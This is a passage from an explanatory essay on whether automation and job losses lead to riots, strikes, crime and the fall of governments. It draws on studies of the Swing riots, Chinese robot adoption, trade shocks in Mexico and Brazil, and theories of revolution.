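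The spinning jenny let one person spin many threads at once. Griffin reports that crowds in Lancashire burned jennies in 1768 and 1769, then grudgingly accepted them because the cotton industry was growing so fast that it hired the people the machines displaced. But when larger, powered jennies arrived there in the late 1770s, a crowd destroyed a mill that used them, after guards had shot dead two people in the crowd. In Somerset, protests in 1776 and 1781 kept most jennies out until the late 1780s.

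If the same holds in emerging economies, automation should cause less unrest near cities where employers are hiring. But English industrial towns offered wage work, whereas many people who move to Lagos or Dhaka find only informal work, so migration may do less to reduce unrest.

### Why hardship predicts riots poorly

In the American Economic Association's *Kill the machines* (2020), Voth compares the Swing riots to a wildfire. He says someone will always throw a match, so the question is why the forest is dry. A model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter suggests that unrest may not spread even when conditions strongly favour it.

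Joining a riot is safer when many others have already joined, because the police are less likely to catch any one person. In the model Granovetter (1978) builds on this fact in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before he will join. Someone who is furious and has little to lose may have a threshold of 0 and will start a riot alone, while a cautious shopkeeper may have a threshold of 90.

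Suppose 100 people are standing in a square, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 now sees one rioter and joins. That makes two, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody else will join a single rioter, so the riot ends. Reporters would probably describe the first crowd as a mob of radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, though 99 of the 100 people are the same.

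The general rule is

r(t+1) = F(r(t)),

where r(t) is the number of people rioting after round t, and F(x) is the number of people whose threshold is x or lower. The riot stops growing when the two sides are equal, so that the people already rioting are exactly those whom a crowd of that size would draw in. In the second crowd, F(1) is 1, so it stops after one person.

This is why average hardship is a poor guide to where riots happen. The first crowd has an average threshold of 49.5 and 100 rioters, while the second has an average threshold of 49.51 and only one rioter. In a third, invented crowd that has suffered much more, all 100 people would join as soon as they saw ten others rioting. Their average threshold is only 10, but nobody riots because nobody is willing to go first.

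Something similar may explain why almost three-quarters of the parishes with a recorded threshing machine had no riot. Two villages could lose the same wages to the same machine and behave differently because one had a man willing to act first. Hardship still mattered because it generally lowers people's thresholds for joining a riot. Figures for thousands of parishes show that machines raised the odds of a riot, but they cannot be used to predict which village would riot next.

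The model also implies that riots should spread, because a riot in one village adds to the number of rioters whom people in the next village know about. Aidt, Leon and Satchell (2021), in *The Social Dynamics of Collective Action*, tested this by following more than 10,000 parishes week by week for 40 weeks. Poverty and land use hardly changed over such a short period, so a sudden rise in riots was probably due to riots nearby. One nearby riot increased the number of riots in a parish by more than half. News of riots travelled through personal contacts and trading fairs, and the researchers found no sign that stagecoaches or newspapers helped to spread them.

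Aidt and Leon-Ablan (2021), in *The Interaction of Structural Factors and Diffusion in Social Unrest*, found that the spread of riots between neighbouring places more than tripled the direct effect of local conditions. Economic distress started riots and also made places more likely to riot after their neighbours did. Places with more potential leaders were no more likely to start riots, but were more likely to join once others had begun.

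This research is in some tension with Griffin's account of the four-day sentence. Aidt and colleagues found that arrests reduced later rioting in the parish where they happened but had no effect on neighbouring parishes, which suggests that rioters paid little attention to arrests elsewhere. The Elham sentence may have been an exception because it came so early, when labourers had little other evidence of how the courts would respond.

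Granovetter's model is limited as an explanation because nobody can observe thresholds in advance, and after a riot a researcher can always find a set of thresholds that would have produced it. The model is more useful as a warning against inferring people's anger from their behaviour. A quiet district may be close to revolt, and a riot may begin among people who are on average no angrier than their neighbours.

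### What followed the riots

A revolution overthrew the French king in July 1830, and Belgium broke away from the Netherlands soon afterwards. Many wealthy people in England feared a revolution at home. The Duke of Wellington's Tory government, which opposed any change to the electoral system, lost office in November, just as the riots peaked. The Tories were already divided, so it is hard to say whether the riots contributed. The Whig government that followed, under Earl Grey, suppressed the riots and proposed giving more people the vote.

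Their bill passed an important vote in the House of Commons in March 1831 by 302 votes to 301. Grey wanted a larger majority and called an election, which became in effect a referendum on reform. Only part of the old parliament had been elected in real contests, and in many districts a landowner chose the members.

In *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) examined whether the riots affected this election, to test a theory that rulers share power when they fear revolution. Promises of higher wages or cheaper bread may not calm anyone, because they are easy to break once the danger has passed, but a wider right to vote is harder to take back.

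Aidt and Franck counted how many of 2,818 riots occurred within 10 kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies. Each additional riot nearby was associated with a rise of 0.47 percentage points in the share of seats won by Whigs and their reforming allies. Between the elections of 1830 and 1831 that share rose from 42.9 to 56.6 per cent in the average constituency. On this estimate the riots alone would have raised it to 48.1 per cent. Aidt and Franck describe this as about half of the increase, though 5.2 points out of 13.7 is closer to two-fifths. Their other methods gave estimates two to five times as large, enough to explain the whole rise.

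The election of 1830 provides a check because it took place before most of the riots. Places that later had riots were no more favourable to the Whigs in that election than other places, so the result probably does not reflect an older difference between districts.

A later paper by the same researchers, *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize* (Aidt and Franck, 2019), gives less support to the idea that the rural riots mattered. It examines how individual members of parliament voted in March 1831. Peaceful campaigning and mass support for reform had an important influence on their votes, violence in towns had some influence, and violence in the countryside had no detectable influence. This may be compatible with the earlier finding, because voters and landowners who had seen barns burn near their homes could have reacted more strongly than politicians in London.

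The riots also played no direct part in the bill's final stages. The House of Lords rejected it in the autumn of 1831, and Grey resigned in May 1832. Unrest followed in the industrial towns, some of it supported by middle-class reformers. The king then promised to appoint enough new lords to pass the bill, and the Tory lords gave way. The Great Reform Act became law on 7 June 1832.

The Reform Act of 1832 moved seats in parliament from tiny old boroughs to the growing industrial cities and raised the share of English people who could vote from 2 or 3 per cent to between 4 and 6 per cent. The new voters were mostly people with property. The farm labourers, whose riots had frightened the old voters, did not get the vote. Aidt and Franck suggest that supporters of limited reform hoped it would separate radical leaders from the poor. If so, the riots led to reform by frightening those in power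 into an alliance with the middle class, and the state survived with much the same people in charge.

Labourers' gains were local and partly temporary. Farmers who had raised wages during the riots often cut them again within weeks, though some landowners began to rent small plots to their workers. The clearest gain was a delay in the return of threshing machines. Griffin notes that in many districts they did not come back into general use until about 1840, because farmers who repaired or replaced them risked arson.

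The effect may have gone beyond threshing. In a 2017 working paper, Caprettini and Voth reported that areas affected by the riots adopted new technology more slowly and registered fewer patents for decades afterwards. Their 2018 summary adds that distance from the riots was not linked to the rate of patenting before 1830. The abstract of the 2020 article omits both results, so they deserve less confidence than the findings on the riots themselves.

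If the result is right, violent protest gave labourers time but slowed progress in their own districts. They could delay threshing machines partly because wheat has to be threshed near where it grows. But if a garment factory in an emerging economy gave up its machines, it might lose its foreign customers.

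## Strikes, crime and violence after job losses in emerging economies

Some people who lose work in today's emerging economies strike or march, and others turn to theft, drug gangs or armed groups. They rarely break machines. The argument that automation endangers governments depends mainly on strikes and marches, which put direct pressure on employers and officials. Murders between rival gangs don't create that pressure, but a state that cannot stop them may lose authority over time. Economists have studied killings more closely than strikes, partly because doctors and the police record killings. Economists' explanations of violence also help to explain who protests.

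### Low wages and rich prizes

In the economist Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime, a person weighs legal earnings against the gains from crime, adjusted for risk. Economists who study civil wars have adapted the model to armed groups. Lower wages mean recruits give up less by joining, which these economists call the opportunity cost effect. More valuable spoils make joining more profitable, which they call the rapacity effect.

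Suppose a farm labourer earns $200 a month and an armed group offers him $260. He would want an extra $80 a month to make up for the danger, so the offer is worth only $180 to him and he stays on the farm. If crop prices fall and his wage drops to $150, he joins. He also joins if his wage stays at $200 but the group starts stealing oil and can offer him $300, which is worth $220 to him.

Dube and Vargas (2013), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, found both effects in Colombia's civil war, in which left-wing guerrillas fought the government and right-wing paramilitaries. They used data on more than 900 municipalities from 1988 to 2005. Coffee takes a lot of labour to grow, while oil takes little labour to produce but brings in a lot of money that armed men can steal. World markets set the prices of both, so price changes have little to do with the fighting in a particular coffee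 or oil district.

The price of coffee fell by 68 per cent between 1997 and 2003. Dube and Vargas report that wages dropped in the Colombian municipalities that grew it, and that guerrilla attacks there rose by 18 per cent relative to other places. Guerrillas and paramilitaries both recruited mostly among rural workers, and the paramilitaries reportedly paid regular wages above the legal minimum.

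Oil had the opposite effect. When its price rose after 1998, oil districts collected more public revenue and suffered more paramilitary attacks. The paramilitaries drilled many holes in the main pipeline to steal oil, and the mayors of six oil towns gave one group control of more than half their budgets. Sugar, bananas, palm oil and tobacco followed the same pattern as coffee, while coal and gold followed that of oil.

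The size of these effects is less certain than their direction. In an earlier draft, Dube and Vargas (2009) estimated that the same fall in coffee prices increased guerrilla attacks by only 4 per cent. Colombia was already at war, so the findings concern how intense a conflict becomes and provide little evidence about whether one starts.

Automation could produce both effects, because it can lower some people's wages while raising national output. Rapacity, however, requires wealth that armed groups can take. Thieves can sell stolen oil almost anywhere, but few people would buy a stolen welding robot, and a software firm may keep its profits in a foreign bank. Gangs could still extort money from factory owners or seize a town budget that factory taxes have enlarged. For most kinds of automation, though, opportunity cost is probably more important.

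### Robots and strikes in China

The most direct evidence on robots and unrest in an emerging economy comes from Giuntella and Wang (2019), *Is an Army of Robots Marching on Chinese Jobs?* The paper is an early version of the research that found robots reduced Chinese workers' employment and hourly pay. The Chinese government publishes no statistics on strikes, so Giuntella and Wang used the Strike Map of China Labour Bulletin, a Hong Kong organisation that campaigned for workers' rights. The map listed the place, date and cause of about 8,000 strikes and labour protests in mainland China between 2011 and 2016.

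Giuntella and Wang calculated the number of incidents per worker in each of China's 31 provinces each year. They measured exposure to robots as the later research did, again using European robot adoption as the instrument. The table shows how many standard deviations strikes and protests rose by when a province's exposure to robots was one standard deviation higher. The brackets contain approximate 95 per cent confidence intervals, the ranges in which the true figures probably lie if the method is sound.

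| Cause of the strike or protest | All industries | Manufacturing only |
|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 0.29 (−0.05 to 0.63) | 0.54 (0.36 to 0.73) |
| Wages | 0.33 (0.03 to 0.64) | 0.64 (0.45 to 0.82) |
| Layoffs, closures and relocations | 0.67 (0.17 to 1.17) | 0.85 (0.32 to 1.38) |

The estimate for all strikes together is weak, since its range includes zero. The estimates are clearer for manufacturing, where most robots are. Robots may have increased strikes over wages as well as over layoffs because people who kept their jobs earned less per hour and worked longer hours.

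There are two reasons to be cautious about these figures. The 186 observations come from only 31 provinces, each measured six times. Provinces are also very large (Guangdong has more than 100 million people), so the robots could be in one city and the strikes in another far away.

China Labour Bulletin's method of finding strikes is another problem. Its staff searched mainly social media, such as Weibo and WeChat, and recorded 184 incidents in 2011 and 2,664 in 2016. Some of that fourteenfold rise probably came from more workers posting about strikes. The researchers controlled for nationwide changes and for differences between provinces in 2000, such as schooling and urbanization, but strikes could still have become easier to detect in some eastern provinces, where robots also spread fastest. Only seven incidents in 2011 concerned layoffs, so the largest estimates start from a very small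 base. The researchers describe the measure as noisy.

The layoff category also includes closures and relocations. If a shoe factory in Guangdong moved to Viet Nam and its workers blocked the gates, the incident would count as layoff-related even if the factory had no robots. Giuntella and Wang checked whether factories moving abroad could explain their results on jobs and pay, but they reported no such check for strikes.

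The strike results do not appear in the main text of the published study. In *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?*, Giuntella, Lu and Wang (2024) report effects on jobs, pay, hours, training and early retirement, and leave the political consequences to future research. They don't explain the omission. They may have doubted the result, or they may have wanted an article about individual workers, since they also left out the analysis of city statistics. The journal checked that their data and code reproduced the published findings, but that check did not cover the strike estimates. These estimates are best treated as a first indication that robots can increase strikes in places that lose jobs to them.

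Robots may also prevent some disputes. VoxChina's *Robots as Guardians* describes research in which Chinese workplaces became safer as exposure to robots rose. One of its measures was how often people searched online for how to certify a workplace injury or claim compensation, both common reasons for workers to take employers to arbitration or court. Older and less educated workers were the most likely to lose work to robots, but those in physically demanding jobs also saw the largest fall in injuries. Robots could therefore reduce legal claims over injuries while adding to conflict over dismissals.

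### Whether strikes lead to robots

Strikes could also cause automation. Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Robots and protest*, examine whether more protest among Chinese workers leads firms to automate. This is plausible because a shortage of factory workers and growing labour activism were raising wages in China when robots began to spread. The Shanghai-based magazine Sixth Tone reports that factory owners automate partly to save on wages and partly to depend less on their workers. Some workers don't see the machines as a threat, because factories are still short of labour and need people to operate them.

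If strikes lead to automation, provinces with many strikes would tend to have more robots even if robots never caused a strike. The European instrument is meant to deal with this problem.

If strikes lead factory owners to automate, they would have the opposite effect to England's Swing riots, which delayed the return of threshing machines because farmers feared arson. Chinese factory workers put pressure on owners mostly by refusing to work, and robots weaken that pressure. A wave of strikes might therefore win higher pay for a few years but leave fewer workers able to strike later.

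### Strikes after China's export slowdown

Because direct evidence on robots is so limited, researchers often study factory job losses caused by trade. Campante, Chor and Li (2019), in *The Political Economy Consequences of China's Export Slowdown*, studied 2013 to 2015, when foreign orders for Chinese goods weakened. They used the same Strike Map but compared 333 prefectures, which are much smaller than provinces and had a median population of 3.25 million.

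For each prefecture, they calculated the yearly change in exports per working-age person. Their instrument was a shift-share prediction that combined the goods each prefecture exported in 2010 with later changes in trade in those goods between other countries.

A prefecture whose exports fell by one standard deviation more, about $841 per worker, had 0.27 more recorded strikes per million workers, a rise of 28 per cent over the median of 0.96. The published version, which adds data for 2016, gives a smaller effect of 16 per cent, according to *How China's Political System Responds to Social Unrest in Economic Slowdowns*, a summary by SCCEI, a research centre at Stanford University. Even the larger estimate means only about two extra recorded strikes every three years in a prefecture with 2.4 million people of working age, though China Labour Bulletin's records missed many strikes.

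Campante and colleagues also checked the strike records against the government's count of labour disputes that went to mediation or arbitration, and found that the two rose together. The ratio of recorded strikes to these disputes was no higher in provinces that lost more exports, which suggests that China Labour Bulletin did not search harder where the economy was in trouble. This makes the records more credible for the study of robots too, though nobody ran the same comparison for provinces with many robots.

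The strikes were mostly about unpaid wages and layoffs. They increased most in manufacturing, less in construction and services, and not at all in mining and transport. Most of the effect seems to have come from firms that stopped exporting altogether. In spring 2015, for instance, several hundred workers marched through Dongguan after their clothing factory closed overnight and its manager disappeared.

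The same loss of exports increased strikes more where more residents were migrants without local registration, who have little access to local welfare. The effect was also larger where more people had been to college, in line with Campante and Chor's earlier research on education and protest. It was smaller where the local government spent more on public security or employed more of the workforce. Falling exports in neighbouring prefectures also increased strikes, so comparisons between places probably miss part of the total effect.

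A migrant whose employer owes her three months' pay loses that money if she goes home, so she has a good reason to protest first. The migrants' behaviour is still a little surprising, because Hirschman's distinction between exit and voice might suggest that people with a village to return to would leave quietly.

### Factory closures and murder in Mexico

Dell, Feigenberg and Teshima (2019), in *The Violent Consequences of Trade-Induced Worker Displacement in Mexico*, studied job losses in a country where criminal groups were already recruiting. Mexican factories sell much of their output to the United States, where they compete with Chinese goods. The researchers used each municipality's original mix of industries and the growth of Chinese exports to the United States to predict how much this competition would hurt it. They compared changes in factory employment and homicide across about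 520 urban municipalities.

Between 2007 and 2010, a one-standard-deviation fall in factory employment, or about five factory jobs for every hundred workers outside farming, increased drug-related killings by an estimated 5.4 per 100,000 people a year. The average increase in these municipalities was 15. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −1 to 12. The researchers found clearer effects on all homicides between 1998 and 2003, when murder was falling nationally, and between 1998 and 2013. Chinese competition hit different towns in different periods, so a few unusual places are unlikely to have produced the result.

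The effect of job losses on drug-related killings was close to zero in municipalities without a drug trade, but where a major trafficking organisation operated, the same loss of jobs increased these killings by about 30 per 100,000. The second estimate is uncertain because the sample is smaller. Dell and colleagues think that traffickers could hire local people as lookouts, their largest group of employees, more cheaply after factories cut jobs, which made smuggling through the town more profitable and led rival groups to fight over it. Cocaine seizures also rose in these municipalities. The estimated effect on killings was more than twice as large when the job losses were among young men with little schooling as when they were among other workers.

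The theories of opportunity cost and rapacity therefore both fit the Mexican case. Job losses made recruits cheaper, which made the route worth fighting for. Trade can also increase violence without job losses. *The downside of NAFTA?* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes a study which found that homicides rose by 26 per cent along likely drug routes in Mexico after its 1994 free-trade agreement with the United States and Canada. The researchers attribute the increase to larger trafficking profits rather than to changes in workers' prospects.

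Dell and colleagues estimate that if Chinese exports to the United States had not grown, the rise in drug killings between 2007 and 2010 would have been about 27 per cent smaller. Killings in their sample rose from around 6,000 a year to more than 20,000, so the reduction would be several thousand deaths a year. The calculation is rough, partly because a gang war in one town can draw fighters away from another.

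They found that people in states that lost more factory jobs were less likely to agree that politicians improved their lives or to consider Mexico democratic. Job losses also led to violence, but municipalities that lost more jobs were no more likely to elect a mayor from a different party.

### Tariff cuts and murder in Brazil

Brazil cut import tariffs in the early 1990s, and some industries lost far more protection than others. In *Economic Shocks and Crime* (2018), Rafael Dix-Carneiro, Rodrigo Soares and Gabriel Ulyssea compared regions whose industries lost a lot of protection with regions whose industries lost little. The homicide rate in the hardest-hit regions rose by nearly half relative to the least affected ones in the years after the tariff cuts.

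The rise was temporary, and by 2010 the difference had disappeared. Employment in the hardest-hit regions had recovered by then, largely through informal work, although pay remained lower than it would otherwise have been. This suggests that having work may matter more for preventing violent crime than how well the work pays. If so, the street trade and casual labour that absorb displaced workers in poor countries may limit violence even when they do little to restore incomes.

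Dix-Carneiro and his co-authors attribute between 75 and 93 per cent of the increase in crime to worse job prospects, after allowing for changes in public services and inequality. Isolating the effect of jobs is harder in Brazil than in Mexico. Dell and colleagues point out that the tariff cuts also affected public spending, and that much of the difference between Brazilian regions was between farming and industrial areas. A region that loses factory jobs may also lose tax revenue and employ fewer police officers.

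### Unemployment and insurgency

In *Do Working Men Rebel?* (2011), Eli Berman and three co-authors compared unemployment with insurgent attacks across parts of Iraq, Afghanistan and the Philippines. They found fewer attacks on government and allied forces where unemployment was higher, and no significant relationship between unemployment and attacks that killed civilians. This conflicts with the opportunity cost account, since attacks should have been more frequent where unemployment was higher if unemployed men were the main source of fighters.

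They offer two explanations. Troops may set up checkpoints and close roads, which reduces attacks but also keeps goods from reaching markets and people from reaching work. Unemployment would then be high in places where soldiers had reduced attacks. Hardship may also make people willing to accept less money for telling the army where a bomb is hidden.

An insurgency also needs few people. In their draft, Dube and Vargas put FARC, the largest Colombian guerrilla group, at 16,000 to 20,000 fighters, in a country of more than 40 million. If a group already has as many recruits as it can feed and arm, higher unemployment won't add many more.

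The Colombian results are stronger evidence on cause and effect, because world coffee prices don't depend on the war in Colombia, whereas unemployment in Iraq depended partly on the fighting there. But the Colombian results come from a conflict in which armed groups hired people much as employers do. Unemployment is less likely to matter where men fight mainly against a foreign army or for a religious cause. Public work programmes have reduced violence in some conflict areas, which suggests that the amount armed groups must pay recruits affects violence at least some of the time.

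The finding implies that mass unemployment from automation would not by itself cause an armed revolt. In Mexico and Colombia, organisations were already hiring when wages fell. A country without such organisations may have hardship and petty crime after job losses, but nothing close to a civil war.

### How closely trade shocks resemble automation

A machine operator who loses her job to a robot has much the same choices as one who loses it to a foreign factory. She can look for other factory work, sell food on the street, leave or protest. The losses can also be of similar size. In the published Chinese study, one standard deviation more robot exposure lowered a person's chance of having a job by 5.4 percentage points, which is close to the loss of five factory jobs per hundred workers in the Mexican study. Evidence from trade shocks is therefore useful for judging how people respond after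 they lose work.

Evidence from the export slowdown is less useful for predicting strikes after automation, because the two kinds of job loss leave employers in different positions. The Dongguan clothing workers marched because a failing firm owed them money. A firm that has just bought robots usually has money, or can borrow it, and will still need some of its workers. It can pay wages on time and offer severance, and it may spread the cuts over several years by not replacing people who leave. Strikes over unpaid wages, which made up most of the increase after the export slowdown, should be much rarer after automation. But the remaining workers can strike for a share of the savings.

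Automation may displace different workers than the export slowdown did. Using city statistics, Giuntella and Wang found that robots reduced employment mainly in state-owned firms and had no significant effect in private ones. After the export slowdown, by contrast, the rise in strikes came from prefectures where private and foreign firms lost orders, while state-owned firms seem to have protected their workers. Workers dismissed by state firms are more likely to blame the government, so their protests could be more political than those of workers whose firms lost foreign customers. However, the city statistics are unreliable because they leave out many migrants.

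Campante and colleagues designed their instrument partly to remove the effect of automation. A factory with new machines may export more and dismiss workers at the same time, which would make rising exports look like a cause of strikes. Their 16 per cent estimate is therefore about lost orders and does not apply directly to robots. Ma and colleagues found that employment held up slightly better in prefectures with more robots during the same slowdown, so robots may have prevented some of these strikes.

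Trade shocks also reduce a region's output, whereas automation often raises it. A government that can tax the extra output has more to spend on police, welfare or public jobs, all of which seem to have limited unrest in China. This advantage disappears if the automation happens abroad. A Mexican town that loses orders to automated American factories loses jobs, profits and tax revenue, much as it would if it lost the orders to China. The evidence from Mexico and Brazil therefore probably applies better to automation abroad than to robots in a country's own factories.

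### Protests about AI and robots

Protests in emerging economies expressly about AI or robots taking jobs appear to have been small so far, and most have involved a single occupation or firm. In July 2025, Mexican voice actors gathered at the Monument to the Revolution in Mexico City to demand rules against copying voices with AI. They complained, among other things, that the national electoral institute had used a clone of a dead actor's voice in a video without permission. They wanted the law to treat a voice as biometric data, like a fingerprint, so that companies would need the owner's consent to copy it. The film industry was a likely place for such a protest because the actors belong to an organised profession and could name both the product that replaced them and the people who used it.

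Protests against layoffs at Tata Consultancy Services in India, which were only partly about AI, did not stop the cuts. The company's workforce fell by nearly 20,000 between July and September 2025, to about 593,000, though the drop includes people who resigned.

In mid-2024 a taxi firm in the Chinese city of Wuhan petitioned the authorities to restrict driverless taxis run by the technology company Baidu, complaining that its own drivers were losing income. Many drivers shared the complaint online, but Baidu continued to operate the cars. The dispute never became a mass protest, perhaps because drivers could still find passengers and because the state supported the technology and could easily have broken up a demonstration.

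Layoffs have sometimes been one of many complaints in larger protests. When Indonesian unions marched on 28 August 2025, they asked for higher wages, an end to outsourcing and a government task force on layoffs. The much larger unrest that followed was mainly about lawmakers' allowances and the death of a delivery rider run over by a police vehicle. Some of the rioters may have been unable to find factory work, but they did not cite automation as a grievance.

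Any link between AI and unrest will be harder to measure in China than the effect of robots was. China Labour Bulletin, whose Strike Map supplied the strike counts for both Chinese studies, closed in June 2025, citing money problems. The government still does not publish its own figures, so researchers will need another source to study whether strikes follow AI layoffs in China.

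## When unrest brings down a government

Most unrest ends with the government still in office. *The 2025 Surge in Global Protests Is Continuing in 2026* (Mantoiu, 2026) reports unrest in more than 70 countries in 2025. Only a handful of them, including Nepal, Madagascar, Bulgaria, Peru and Serbia, lost a president or prime minister. Fewer than one country in ten therefore seems to have gone from unrest to the fall of a leader, the last step in the argument that automation threatens political stability. The share is presumably higher among countries with large protests, since many of the 70 had only small ones.

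### Money, elites and soldiers

Because anger is more common than revolution, the American sociologist Theda Skocpol looked for other causes. In *States and Social Revolutions* (1979), she compared France from 1789, Russia in 1917 and China from 1911 with countries that had similar troubles but no revolution. In all three, stronger foreign rivals put the state under pressure it could not withstand. The French and Chinese monarchies needed more money, and powerful landowners blocked the reforms that would have raised it. Russia's army collapsed in the First World War. Once officials could no longer enforce their orders, peasants could attack the landlords they had resented for generations.

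Russia had upheavals in 1905 and 1917, but only the second brought down the government. In 1905, strikes, peasant risings and mutinies spread while the empire was losing a war with Japan. The tsar made peace, promised an elected parliament and used loyal troops to crush the remaining rebels. In 1917, soldiers in the capital joined the crowds, and the monarchy fell in little more than a week.

Jack Goldstone, another American sociologist, combined these pressures in *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World* (1991):

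political stress = the state's financial distress × rivalry within the elite × potential for mass mobilisation

Because Goldstone multiplied the three parts, moderate trouble in all of them can raise stress more than severe trouble in one. Suppose each part is 1 in a normal year. If factory closures double the potential for mass mobilisation and nothing else changes, stress rises to 2. In a second country where each part rises by half, stress is 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4, so that country is in more danger even though its people are less ready to revolt. Goldstone estimated the parts from historical figures such as wages, taxes and university enrolment, so the result depends on which figures a researcher chooses.

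Automation might lead more people to protest. It might also reduce tax revenue, as Ortiz and Shoulder fear, although robots in a country's own factories may raise revenue instead. AI's largest effect might be to increase rivalry within the elite. Goldstone thought this rivalry grew when too many educated people competed for too few posts, and office careers are the ones most exposed to AI.

Iran's 1979 revolution fit poorly with Skocpol's theory because the shah had oil money and an undefeated army. Enormous crowds kept returning to the streets, many soldiers deserted, and the generals declared the army neutral. A government can therefore lose its army's support without losing a war. The researcher Sam Nadel told the Irish broadcaster RTÉ that governments can survive long protests, though often only while the security services support them.

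### Why rulers give up power

Rulers can also make concessions before they lose control. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson analysed this choice in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). Aidt and Franck tested the book's theory on England's reform of 1832. A simplified version of the theory works as follows.

Suppose a country has 10 rich people, who control the government, and 90 poor ones. The rich receive 40 of its yearly income of 100, and the poor receive 60. A revolution would permanently destroy 30 per cent of this income, but the poor would share the remaining 70. They would gain 10 a year by revolting, so their threat to revolt is credible. In general, the poor gain from revolting if the rich receive a larger share of income than the revolution would destroy. The rich could prevent the revolution by giving the poor 10 every year.

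The payments may stop once the crowds go home. Suppose the poor can organise in only one year out of ten. Even if the rich gave up their whole income in that year, the poor would receive 100 then and 60 in each of the other nine years, or 640 over the decade. A revolution would give them 700. No temporary payment is enough, so the rulers must use force or give up control of taxation, for example by allowing free elections. If the poor can organise every second year, the same payments would give them 800 over the decade, more than a revolution would, and the rulers can keep power by paying them.

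Strong unions can make a government safer, because their members can enforce a deal. Informal workers protest rarely and suddenly, so they have less reason to believe a promise of jobs or higher pay. This supports the narrow version of Rodrik's argument, that a government facing unorganised people has nobody to negotiate with.

Automation has an uncertain effect in this model. If it raises the owners' share of income from 40 to 50, revolt becomes more attractive to the poor. But if much of that income comes from software firms that would leave the country after a revolution, it might destroy half of all income, and the poor would gain nothing. The model also assumes that each class acts as one person. In Granovetter's account of crowds, however, 90 people with the same interest may all wait for someone else to start, and Skocpol and Goldstone both thought that divisions among the rich helped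 bring governments down.

### The revolutions of 1848

In February 1848 a crowd in Paris drove out King Louis-Philippe. Within weeks, rulers in Vienna, Berlin and many smaller capitals had dismissed ministers and promised constitutions. Journeymen tailors, joiners and weavers fought on the barricades, and many of their trades had been declining for years because of factory goods, cheap ready-made clothing and too many apprentices.

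The 1844 weavers' revolt in Silesia, then a Prussian province, never endangered the government, though writers who blame machines for unrest often cite it. The weavers worked by hand at home, and automation abroad hurt them because they competed with machine-made British cloth. In June, weavers in two villages attacked merchants who had cut their pay, wrecking one firm's house and account books. Prussian soldiers shot eleven people dead and ended the revolt within days. The revolution in Berlin came almost four years later.

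*Economic Crises and the European Revolutions of 1848* (Berger and Spoerer, 2001) argues that food prices explain why so many governments gave way in the same few weeks of 1848. A decline that lasted for decades cannot explain that timing. Poor families spent between two-thirds and three-quarters of their income on food. Berger and Spoerer collected grain prices for 27 countries from 1820 to 1850 and predicted each year's price from those of the previous five years. They counted a price as a shock if it exceeded the prediction by more than twice the model's usual error.

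| Grain prices, 1845–48 | Revolution, or major reform to prevent one | Neither |
|---|---|---|
| Shock | 20 countries | 1 (Norway) |
| No shock | 1 (Denmark) | 5 (England, Finland, Russia, Spain, Sweden) |

Grain prices had already fallen by early 1848, so the researchers also had to explain why the revolutions came later. Families who paid more for bread bought less cloth, credit became scarce, textile firms failed and railway building slowed. The researchers estimate that expensive grain in 1847 accounted for about a third of the fall in Prussian textile output in 1848 and just under a quarter of the fall in French manufacturing. Many people probably had lost work shortly before the revolutions, but mainly because customers had less to spend, not because machines had replaced them. England, the most mechanised country in Europe, had neither a slump in manufacturing nor a revolution.

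The match between prices and revolutions is weaker than it looks in the table. Fifteen of the 27 "countries" were German states or parts of the Austrian Empire, where prices moved together and news from Paris arrived at about the same time. Six of the 21 events counted as revolutions were reforms that rulers made to avoid violence. The researchers had no suitable prices for Ireland, where famine killed about a million people without bringing down the government. They also note that a similar rise in food prices in 1854–55 caused no unrest. They conclude that people joined the crowds because of hunger and took their demands from liberal and democratic ideas.

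In February 1848, the National Guard, a citizens' militia, refused to defend the French king, and a republic replaced the monarchy. The new government set up workshops for the unemployed of Paris, which soon enrolled more than 100,000 men. When the government moved to close them in June, workers again built barricades, but this time the army and much of the Guard fought for the government and crushed the uprising in four days.

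### How unemployed Germans voted around 1930

Germany's democracy collapsed after a far larger loss of jobs. Registered unemployment reached about six million in early 1932, mostly because of the Depression, although mines and factories had also cut jobs by mechanising in the 1920s. Because ballots were secret, Gary King and three co-authors used district totals to estimate how different groups voted in *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler* (2008). They found that unemployed workers turned disproportionately to the Communists, while the Nazis gained most among people whom the slump had made poorer but who were less likely to be unemployed, such as shopkeepers and other self-employed people. These estimates suggest that job losses can endanger a democracy even if the people who lose their jobs don't support the party that destroys it. Unemployment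 alone did not put Hitler in office. The Nazis won 37 per cent of the vote in July 1932 and 33 per cent that November, and President Hindenburg appointed him chancellor in January 1933 after conservative politicians had quarrelled over who should govern.

### Governments that have fallen since 2011

A shortage of jobs for young people has helped bring down several governments in emerging economies in recent years. The evidence that automation caused the shortage is much weaker.

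| Fall | Trigger | Part played by scarce jobs | Evidence of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunisia, January 2011 | A street vendor set himself on fire after officials seized his goods | Large; nearly 30 per cent of young people in the workforce were unemployed | Indirect; mechanised mines had cut jobs in one region |
| Egypt, February 2011 | Police brutality and the example of Tunisia | Substantial; youth unemployment was about 25 per cent | None |
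| Bangladesh, August 2024 | Quotas for government jobs | Large; students wanted secure public posts | Indirect; garment exports grew with few extra jobs |
| Nepal, September 2025 | A ban on social media, and anger over corruption | Substantial; youth unemployment was about 20 per cent | None |
| Madagascar, October 2025 | Power cuts and water shortages | In the background, alongside widespread poverty | None |
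| Peru, October 2025 and February 2026 | Rising crime, after earlier protests over pensions | Small | None |

Tunisia comes closest to a case in which automation helped bring down a government. The state-owned phosphate company in the Gafsa region replaced underground mines with open-cast ones that used heavy machinery, and cut its workforce from about 14,000 in 1980 to around 5,000 by 2007. In January 2008 it published a short list of new recruits that residents considered rigged, and they protested for about six months before the police and army suppressed them. Some writers see these protests as a rehearsal for the uprising that toppled the government in 2011, but that uprising began in Sidi Bouzid, a farming area. The company also cut jobs because of a government programme to reduce costs, so machines were only part of the reason.

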